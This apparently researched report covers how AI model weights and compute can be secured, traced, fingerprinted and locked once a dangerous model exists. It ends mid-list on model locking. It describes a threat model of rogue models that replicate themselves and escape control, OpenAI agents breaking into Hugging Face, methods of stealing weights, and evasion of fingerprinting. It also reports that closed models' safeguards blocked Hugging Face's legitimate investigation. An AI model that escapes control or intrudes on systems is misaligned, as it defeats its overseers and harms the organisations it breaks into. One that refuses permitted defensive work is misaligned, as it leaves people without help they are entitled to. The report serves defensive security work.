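# Controlling model weights or controlling compute once a dangerous AI model exists

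## What can still be controlled once a dangerous model has been trained?

Running an artificial intelligence (AI) model requires its weights, which are a file of numbers, and computer chips fast enough to calculate with them. A government or company that wants to restrain a dangerous model after its training can therefore try to keep the weights from people who might misuse them, or try to control the chips. The first approach is usually called weight security. The second is a branch of compute governance, where "compute" means the chips, software and data centres that AI work depends on.

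### Weights, training and inference

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights are set during training rather than chosen by programmers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. The result is a very long list of numbers that holds whatever the model has learned. For the largest models that anyone can download, the list takes up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which is small enough to fit on a portable hard drive.

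Producing a model's weights is slow and expensive. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power, occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Few organisations can attempt a training run of this size, and a government that looks for one has a fair chance of finding it, because the run keeps an enormous cluster of chips in continuous use for weeks.

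Inference is the use of a finished model. Chips combine a user's question with the weights to produce an answer. One answer takes a minute fraction of the computation used in training, and RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer "reasoning" models use more computation because they generate long intermediate steps before they answer, but the gap between training a model and running it remains very wide. Barnett compares the 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs needed to train a frontier model with the cluster of a few needed to run it, although the second figure varies a good deal with the model and the number of users. He adds that the gap reflects current methods and might narrow with later ones.

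Inference can therefore run anywhere that has the model's weights and adequate hardware, such as the developer's own data centre, a rented cloud server or a university machine room. It can also run on hijacked hardware. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* story, describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers, install their own AI models and run them at the victim's expense, much as earlier hackers hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the groups was a Chinese espionage team, according to the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence unit.

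RAND chose to study the protection of weights, rather than of training data or source code, because a thief who has the weights needs much less than a rival who starts from scratch. The rival has to assemble the chips, data, money and accumulated research techniques that went into the weights, all of which are hard to get. The thief needs only chips for inference and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network the numbers fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and an outsider might work it out from the structure of the file. That leaves the chips, hence the claim that compute is the only chokepoint left once weights have leaked. A chokepoint is a resource that every user needs and that has few enough suppliers for someone to control it.

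### What makes a model dangerous

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours halting frontier AI development, offers a test with four parts. A model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of them:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
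- someone could modify it so that it helps to develop such a system.

A model that could never hurt anyone by itself still meets the test if it does AI research well enough, because whoever runs it could make rapid progress towards a more dangerous model through inference alone, without starting with another giant training run. Barnett especially worries about this case because automated research is less obviously dangerous than, say, a model that designs pathogens, and developers have strong reasons to want automated research.

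Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who holds the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. An evaluator can therefore learn little from a refusal about what the model can do once someone else has the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of models with public weights has to examine them after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI ran a similar test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned them adversarially and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

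The test sets no limit on how much modification counts, so a great many models might qualify with enough further training. It is also hard to apply. Barnett concedes that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before it is trained, or how to measure whether a system could set off the development of a dangerous successor, so a developer may learn only afterwards that it has crossed the line. He treats the systems that existed when he wrote as below that line.

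*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models, draws the line differently. It considers a model's capability together with where it runs, who might misuse it and how well society could absorb the damage. The same model can therefore be tolerable behind a company's safeguards but intolerable as a free download, so the framework recommends more conservative triggers for models whose weights will be public. This approach is sensible for a developer deciding whether to publish. Barnett's test is more useful after training, because a model can quickly change hands and the test's result doesn't depend on who has it.

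### A file that copies and chips that do not

Copying a terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. The copy is as good as the original, and further copies are just as easy to make. Because the original stays where it was, the owner may not notice the copying.

Once a model's weights have been released, nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Legal terms add little control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models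 although the licence forbade it.

Unlike model weights, each chip has to be manufactured and can be in only one place at a time. Barnett describes a supply chain in which a few plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of firms supply essential inputs such as the fastest memory and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A government can therefore license sales, restrict exports, register owners and send inspectors.

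Hardware is not easy to control, and there are ways to protect weights, though they have to work before the first copy gets out. Chips already sold are much harder to trace than chips leaving the factory, and some disappear from the records through smuggling. The same chips can run harmless and dangerous models, so a control on hardware has to single out the dangerous use or block every use, whereas a control on the weights affects only the model in question. RAND considers the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a short document. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the raw weights, so a developer can give them an interface that makes copying hard.

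### Four situations

What either approach can reach depends on who has the weights. There are four main possibilities.

| Situation | Who holds the weights | Whom controls must restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the developer | The developer itself, including its staff |
| 2 | The developer and a few unauthorised parties | A foreign state or a criminal group |
| 3 | Anyone who cares to download them | The public, with states and criminals among it |
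| 4 | The model, running and copying itself outside anyone's control | The model |

**Situation 1.** While only the developer has the weights, everyone else reaches the model through the developer's servers, usually with an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor what people ask for and cut them off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and reported them. Companies can also choose their users in advance. Google is withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public and giving it to selected cybersecurity experts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية*, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited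 number of trusted organisations.

None of this restrains the company that developed the model. Barnett thinks a government that considered the model too dangerous to use at all would have to monitor the company's own inference, and that ordering the model deleted would not be enough. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and no one has a method for proving to a suspicious rival that all of them are gone.

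In **situation 2**, a theft or an employee with a grievance puts the model's weights in a few more hands. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier concluded that at least one leading model of its day, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both statements can be true if a leak need not be a theft. Meta's model ended up online, which suggests that situation 2 can be brief.

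Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, describes letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, to five American AI companies. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to access their model weights. He warned that theft by China could erase the American lead, while theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger everyone. A major state has its own data centres and good reason to keep stolen weights secret, whereas a criminal group has to rent or hijack machines and might sell the weights on. Barnett thinks authorities could perhaps stop further spread while few people have the weights, though they would struggle to verify that they had succeeded.

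**Situation 3.** Thieves can publish weights, but so far most published weights have come from the developers themselves. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K3. "Open source" is a stricter term that also covers the training code and, on most definitions, information about the data, which few of these developers share. In an interview with CBS News, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control how you deal with the helper and others let you take it home.

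Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. However, Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest of these models still takes substantial compute and expertise, so they expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

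The public also includes people with good reasons to run such models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work as a suspected attack. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. Any restriction on the public would also restrict these users. Situation 3 can also involve models close to the frontier. The Singapore Consensus puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues put the lag at under a year.

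**Situation 4.** The model itself is the operator, so there is no human operator to arrest, sanction or bargain with. Researchers use the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities that would let a model obtain computing resources, copy its weights to new servers and adjust when people try to shut it down. A rogue model uses these abilities to run outside the control of its developer or any other authorised operator and pursue its own ends. Barnett notes that a model might spread widely and still be far from able to do large-scale harm. He is concerned with models that have these abilities and are also catastrophically dangerous. This situation could begin from any of the others, since a model can escape from the servers of a developer, a thief or a hobbyist. Like any other operator, a rogue model would need machines to run on.

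Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private. The July break-in at Hugging Face is the closest public event, and Asharq Al-Awsat reports that OpenAI missed the activity at first and took weeks to bring it under control. A model that copied itself from server to server would have to break into other systems and also complete the separate task of copying its own weights there and running them.

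## How well can developers stop the weights from being copied?

Unless a developer publishes its model, the first unauthorised copy of the weights has to come from machines the developer owns or rents. Protecting those machines is mostly ordinary computer security, except that a single file can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars while many employees and customers need to use it every day.

The usual terms for describing weight security come from RAND's 2024 report. Sella Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 specialists, including government security officials and staff of leading AI companies, and compared their answers with published accounts of real break-ins. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, which they call attack vectors, and defined five classes of attacker and five matching Security Levels, SL1 to SL5.

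### Attackers and Security Levels

Many of the 38 attack vectors are familiar crimes, such as exploiting outdated software, bribing employees, or tricking them into giving up passwords. Others usually require a state's resources, such as picking up stray electromagnetic signals from equipment, getting data out of a network with no outside connection, or seizing a building with soldiers. RAND listed a method if someone had used it successfully in practice, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

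The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods seem out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for the two stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

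A strong defence in one place does not make up for a gap in another. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Basic encryption, access controls and access records |
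| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disloyal employees | No direct reading of the weights; dedicated machines; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Protection of weights during use; hardware limits on outgoing data |
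| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation; verified hardware; supervised access for everyone |

SL2 means applying good industry practice everywhere. It does not address disloyal employees, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 up, a company has to assume that the attacker already works there or controls the computer of someone who does. It therefore needs two independent layers of security, so that one can fail without exposing the weights.

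Intelligence agencies are harder to stop because they collect zero-days, software flaws unknown to the software's maker. At SL4, a company builds protection at the critical points into specialised hardware, rather than relying on software or general-purpose hardware, and has four independent layers of protection. RAND estimates that the top states can mount operations of this class more than 100 times a year.

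SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that those states care about most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of public knowledge. The document is a first detailed draft of SL5 requirements, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. RAND's own outline of SL5 has eight independent layers, and RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

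### The main defences

The simplest protection is to keep few copies and give few people access to them. At SL2, a company stores the weights on servers, never on laptops, and searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else and not shared with a cloud provider's other customers. Researchers cannot make another copy for convenience, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.

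RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces can make this choice easier, since far more people can safely work with a model if none of them can read its weights.

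Encryption works well for weights in storage or in transit, but chips normally need the decrypted numbers to calculate with, so a readable copy exists in memory whenever the model runs. Confidential computing can narrow this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed area of the hardware that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, cannot read. The hardware can also give an outsider cryptographic proof of which software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Confidential computing protects weights on the developer's own machines, while model locking is meant to make a copy useless elsewhere.

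Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the chips on sale in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to help enforce the separation, and the manufacturers' guarantees do not cover physical attacks on the hardware. Current products also do not prevent someone from combining permitted operations to leak the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses some of these gaps by removing the main processor from the trusted part of the system and checking the order in which operations run.

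Hardened interfaces let people use the weights without seeing them. Customers only need to send and receive text. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model can send inputs, receive the last layer's outputs, and send back the corrections needed for training. RAND warns that even a narrow interface can leak. Someone who can repeatedly call a function that returns one weight at a time can collect all of them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ban interactive programming wherever software has direct access to the weights, and allow only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. This makes research harder, because researchers often learn about a model by trying things and seeing the results immediately.

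Physical security at SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, and guards who frequently sweep the premises for intruders. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Their rooms have shielding against radio signals, interlocking double doors and no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest clearance have to be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

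The company would grant that clearance. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five levels of sensitivity and propose screening people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Applicants would fill in a form modelled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances, but the company could check their answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against a hostile state and suggest that government may have to take part. Privacy laws in California, where several leading AI companies are based, may also make it difficult to monitor employees closely.

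### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data can slow theft because model weights are large. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, copying the same file takes 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. Compressing the file would shorten both times proportionally.

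Thiergart and colleagues make a cap on outgoing data the last line of defence, because it still works if every other measure fails and nobody notices the theft. The cap would apply to data leaving a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building where all work on the weights takes place. It works only if the model is much larger than the results that people need from it. To stay under the limit, a developer could discard the model's intermediate reasoning or combine the results of many experiments before sending anything out. Their draft sets no figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and who the attackers are.

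RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were very effective and caused almost no disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate work. The effect on legitimate work depends largely on what the model is for. An answer of 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes of plain text, so a limit of 1 gigabyte a day allows about 250,000 answers. That is plenty for a research group but far too few for a popular chatbot.

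A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so it protects them only as well as the physical security does.

### The SL5 Standard and the companies' own commitments

The SL5 Standard dates from March 2026 and became public in May. It has 43 controls in ten families, covering subjects such as access, staff, buildings and suppliers. The controls supplement a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what they would have to add. Thiergart and colleagues call the standard a preliminary draft and limit it to work that has long lead times. Reaching SL5 would take many further controls.

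The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a company could put it in place within six months of deciding to. It mainly has in mind companies that are close to automating their own AI research. A model that can do that research would be an obvious target for rival states.

Some security work has to start years earlier, and chips are the clearest example. A manufacturer has to build security features into a chip's design before sending it to the factory, so a customer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation. Buildings are slow too, because the shielding and continuous walls should be part of the original construction. Staff need vetting before they can start, and if private vetting is inadequate, government checks might require a new law.

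Some of the requirements may not be achievable even with time. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker. They are also unsure whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attack by a capable state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. The standard also lists a model trying to copy itself out as a threat, but includes no measures specifically against it.

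Current practice at AI companies is well below this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, leading developers' best practices do not reach SL5, and on the present course these developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The institute hosts the Task Force and is arguing for its own project, but security staff from the companies helped draft the standard. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also concluded that neither AI companies nor existing data centres could prevent a state from stealing weights.

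The companies' public promises were modest when Nevo examined them in 2025. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* notes that Google DeepMind planned SL2 security, which does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have revised these documents since then, and their actual security may differ from what they promised.

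Outsiders cannot easily check how well the weights are protected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. NIST began to address data centres in its July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats to them and gaps in their security. Even the SL5 Standard relies on a company's own security chief to certify the company's buildings, and the standard's drafters wonder how much assurance that gives.

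Nevo expects competition to keep security weak. A company bears only part of the damage if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and it falls behind rivals if it alone accepts the delays that strict security brings. He wants the US government to develop the necessary tools in advance, so that companies can adopt them quickly when a model warrants it. Companies would still face delays, but only once they adopted the tools.

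### Storing a model and serving it to users

A developer can protect a model that nobody is using by encrypting the file, disconnecting the machine and keeping the key elsewhere. To serve the model to the public, it has to load decrypted weights into chips at many sites, keep those sites online around the clock, and accept requests from strangers. Each site has its own staff, suppliers and building, and the weights are only as secure as the least secure site. If customers run the model on their own premises, the developer also depends on their security.

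Public use also weakens the cap on outgoing data. If 100 million people each receive one 1,000-token answer a day, the answers total about 400 gigabytes, so the daily limit has to be at least that high. A thief who used 1 per cent of that limit could copy a terabyte in 250 days. A thief who used a larger share would need less time but would be easier to notice.

The SL5 Standard avoids this problem by excluding public access. Its network supports development, training and the company's internal use, and has no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the value of the most advanced models will increasingly come from research inside the company. A developer that also sold access to the same model would need other protection for the copies that served its customers.

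The isolation would also complicate training runs that companies may want to spread over several sites, because two weight enclaves could not be connected by a network. Staff would have to carry any data above the limit between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers could reorganise training so that sites exchange results only once a day, but admit that training across distant sites may be infeasible.

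The outlook has improved since 2024 for facilities that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies or governments can build such facilities to SL5 now, with proven technology. The design has strictly separated parts, data diodes (devices that let data travel in only one direction), fixed software and few connections. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions rule out many ordinary uses. The two RAND conclusions are compatible, because the 2024 benchmark also had to cover training, research and models sold to the public.

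Nevo had proposed small facilities of this kind as a first step. He suggested that they could also house a model whose danger became clear only after training. He estimated that full-scale centres would need tens of billions of dollars and government leadership. If a suitable facility is ready, a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell can therefore protect it much better than one that keeps selling it.

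### Can any defence hold against a top state operation?

RAND's experts disagreed most on this question. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever significantly hinder a state's highest-priority operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

There are good reasons for pessimism. A state that has already paid for its tools and its access to networks can attack one more target at little extra cost, so estimates based on the full cost of an attack overstate the defender's security. Most intrusions by the most capable groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, so the public record understates the threat.

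Companies may also adopt the measures only in part. RAND found that the most controversial parts of SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A company under commercial pressure could easily settle for a weaker version and describe it as equivalent. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of theft. If a defence held the chance of a successful theft to 10 per cent a year for each state that tried, the chance of at least one theft over two years would be 19 per cent with one state and 47 per cent with three, assuming the attempts were independent.

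A defence can be worth having even if it only delays the theft. A stolen model gives a state an advantage only until the state can get an equally good one another way. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so if that gap persists, a two-year delay would remove most of the advantage. The delay would also give others time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could find. Strong security also makes an attack riskier for the state, because every use of a zero-day risks exposing a flaw that it could have used elsewhere.

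Delay has less value if the model is dangerous in itself. A system that could help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it is stolen two years later, unless defences against the pathogen have improved by then. The delay also ends early if a rival gains the same capability without the weights, through distillation or by learning the developer's methods. RAND judged in a later report that those methods are far harder to contain than weights, since they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

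Security that fails against the strongest states may still stop everyone else, including the criminal groups most likely to sell or publish a copy. Most of the benefit of SL3 and SL4 probably comes from stopping these less capable attackers.

These measures do little against the developer's own government. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret, and it warns that companies are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Such a government can demand the weights by law or send armed officers to the data centre.

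## Can copies be traced, locked or destroyed?

A data centre's defences protect only the copies inside it. A developer or government can try to trace other copies to their source, make them useless without a key, or delete them.

### Signatures and registries

Provenance tracking records or detects where a copy of a model came from and which model it was derived from. It has four main methods.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What the checker needs |
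|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file is exactly the one the developer signed | The file and the developer's public key |
| Planted fingerprint | The model has a secret pattern that its developer put there | Answers from the model, and the secret |
| Derivation test using answers | The model answers more like the suspected parent than like unrelated models | Answers from all the models compared |
| Derivation test using internals | The model processes text much as the suspected parent does | The model's internal calculations, which usually means its weights |

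To sign a model, a developer runs the file through a hash function, which computes a short code from the contents, and signs the code with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the code, so the check fails. A valid signature shows, with practically no chance of error, that nobody has altered the file since the holder of the key signed it. Signing protects downloaders from tampered versions, but it does little against a thief, who can discard the signature and keep the weights, and the signature no longer matches the file after even light fine-tuning.

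A registry lists released models, their signatures and the older models they came from. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), and its users increasingly post altered versions of existing ones. The registry depends on honest entries. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the model out or name a false parent, so investigators also need evidence from the model itself.

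### Planted fingerprints

A developer can fingerprint a model before release by fine-tuning it to give particular responses to certain secret prompts. If a company later sells access to a model that the developer suspects is a copy, the developer can send the model those prompts and count the matching responses. This requires only the access that any customer has.

A match could also happen by chance, so the method needs many prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025) planted 24,576 of them in a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights without noticeably harming its performance. They choose each response at random from a few sensible but uncommon words. If there are *k* such words, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in *k* chance of giving the right one, and the probability that it matches more than *m* out of *M* prompts is at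 most exp(−2(*m* − *M*/*k*)²/*M*). With 100 prompts and three possible words for each, an unrelated model would match at most about 33 on average, and would have less than a one in a million chance of matching more than 60.

Thousands of prompts also help because each test may reveal one. A company that sees a secret prompt can block it next time, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each prompt works only once. A developer that shares its weights with several partners can also plant a different set of fingerprints in each copy, then trace a leaked copy to the partner who had it. Partners might compare their copies to find the differences, but a large number of fingerprints makes those differences harder to exploit. After fine-tuning on general instructions, more of these fingerprints survived than with earlier designs.

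Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train a model to end its answers in one subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, with sentences that follow secret templates. The templates specify relations between ideas, so sentences with different wordings can match the same template. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 100 new questions in that subject and claims the model if more than 22 answers fit the templates. This threshold keeps the risk of claiming an unrelated model below one in a thousand.

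Sun and colleagues tested the method on 57 combinations of model and alteration. It detected the fingerprint in all of them and in none of the unmarked models. The alterations included fine-tuning, compression and distillation (training another model on the first one's answers). The models were small, with 3 billion to 7 billion weights, and the simulated thief did not know the templates or the test questions.

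Other fingerprints have a mixed record. *DNF* (2026) reports that two further rounds of fine-tuning cut the detection rate of one older fingerprint, HashChain, to zero but left that of another, Instructional Fingerprinting, at 100 per cent. Instructional Fingerprinting also survived merging, in which someone blends the weights of two models with the same architecture. But *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging rapidly erased a version of the same fingerprint. The two papers tested different models, and each proposed a new fingerprint, so neither is a neutral comparison. Still, the results suggest that developers can't assume a fingerprint that survives one kind of alteration will survive others.

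Fingerprints are less reliable when a thief tries to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent schemes and completely evaded detection under all of them, while the models remained useful.

### Tests of whether one model derives from another

A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model can still look for signs that another model was derived from it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to a suspect model and its supposed parent, and count how often both give the same next word or part of a word. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, because any model would complete those in the same way.

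Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the count means little alone. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also compare the suspect with a group of unrelated models. They conclude that it derives from the supposed parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any of the others. If a suspect agreed with the supposed parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and with the unrelated model it agreed with most on 500, the test would report a relationship, because chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

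Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. Many of the models were fine-tuned versions of others, so these figures already reflect ordinary fine-tuning. Heavier changes can hide a relationship, and two medical models developed independently might look related because they give similar answers. The largest models had 4 billion weights, and the researchers did not test the method against people deliberately trying to evade detection.

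An investigator searching a large site for copies of one dangerous model would probably see more false alarms than these figures suggest. In the larger of the two test collections, 383 of the 531 models derived from others. If only one model in a thousand on the site derived from the dangerous one, even a low error rate among the other 999 could produce more false alarms than correct matches. The test would be more useful for choosing which models to examine further.

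Someone with access to a model's internals can compare it more closely with its suspected parent. A language model passes text through its layers, each of which changes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use 200 test passages to measure how much each layer changes the list, how that amount differs from one layer to the next, and how far the numbers have moved from their starting values. They then compare the pattern with the suspected parent's.

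They compared 14 source models with 56 candidates, and the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. It also gave nearly perfect similarity scores to six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including some that others had trained extensively on code or mathematics. Tang and colleagues report that it withstands an attacker who knows the method but not the test passages. The largest model they used had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

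Three earlier methods, which compare the lists of numbers themselves, wrongly classified between 71 and 100 per cent of the unrelated pairs as related. The errors were partly statistical. The usual measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers when there were few test passages and very long lists. A corrected version gave 0.001. The correction did not remove all the errors, because models trained on similar data do represent text in similar ways. Two other methods, which compare the weights directly, never classified unrelated models as related, but they missed 6 and 8 per cent of the related ones.

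These results matter in a dispute, because a false accusation could lead to a lawsuit or, between governments, a more serious conflict. But the most accurate test also requires the most access. Investigators can run it on a public download or a seized server, but not on a copy in a foreign state's secret data centre. Even the methods that need only the model's answers are useless if the holder never lets outsiders ask it questions.

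Gomes describes provenance tracking as attribution after the fact, which cannot prevent misuse. Tracing may lead to the person who leaked a model or to a company selling access to it, and fear of being identified may deter some leakers and sellers. But the copy keeps working until someone uses that information to shut down the machines it runs on.

### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so no central server holds it.

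After the LLaMA weights leaked, Meta sent takedown notices, including one to the software site GitHub over a program that downloaded them. The notices removed particular pages, but they could not stop torrent users from sharing the files or delete the copies on their machines. Meta did not publicly name the source of the leak. A different fingerprint in each researcher's copy might have identified it, but could not have recovered the weights. Meta kept giving researchers access, and in July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

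The second leak involved Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model named "miqu" on Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer.

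Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the file, but Mensch left a comment on the file's page suggesting that the user consider giving credit. Other people soon merged miqu with different models and posted the results. This kind of alteration erased fingerprints in some of the 2026 tests.

Someone with legitimate access to the weights leaked Mistral's model, and apparently Meta's too. Both companies could easily identify the leaked models as their own, since Meta's files were openly labelled and Mistral recognised its work, but neither had a way to recover the weights.

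As of December 2025, no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed, but the companies' answers to Khanna's letters could change that if he publishes them.

### Locking weights to authorised chips

Model locking would make stolen files useless by encrypting the weights so that only authorised chips can decrypt them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include it in a plan for pausing large training runs worldwide. In their version, the lock is in place from the start of training:

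1. A chipmaker adds a secure processor that controls everything going into and out of the GPU.
2. During training, the processor encrypts any part of the weights before it leaves the chip.
3. The developer trains and tests the model on these chips, but cannot use the saved files anywhere else.
4. An outside body assesses the model and decides whether to issue a decryption key.
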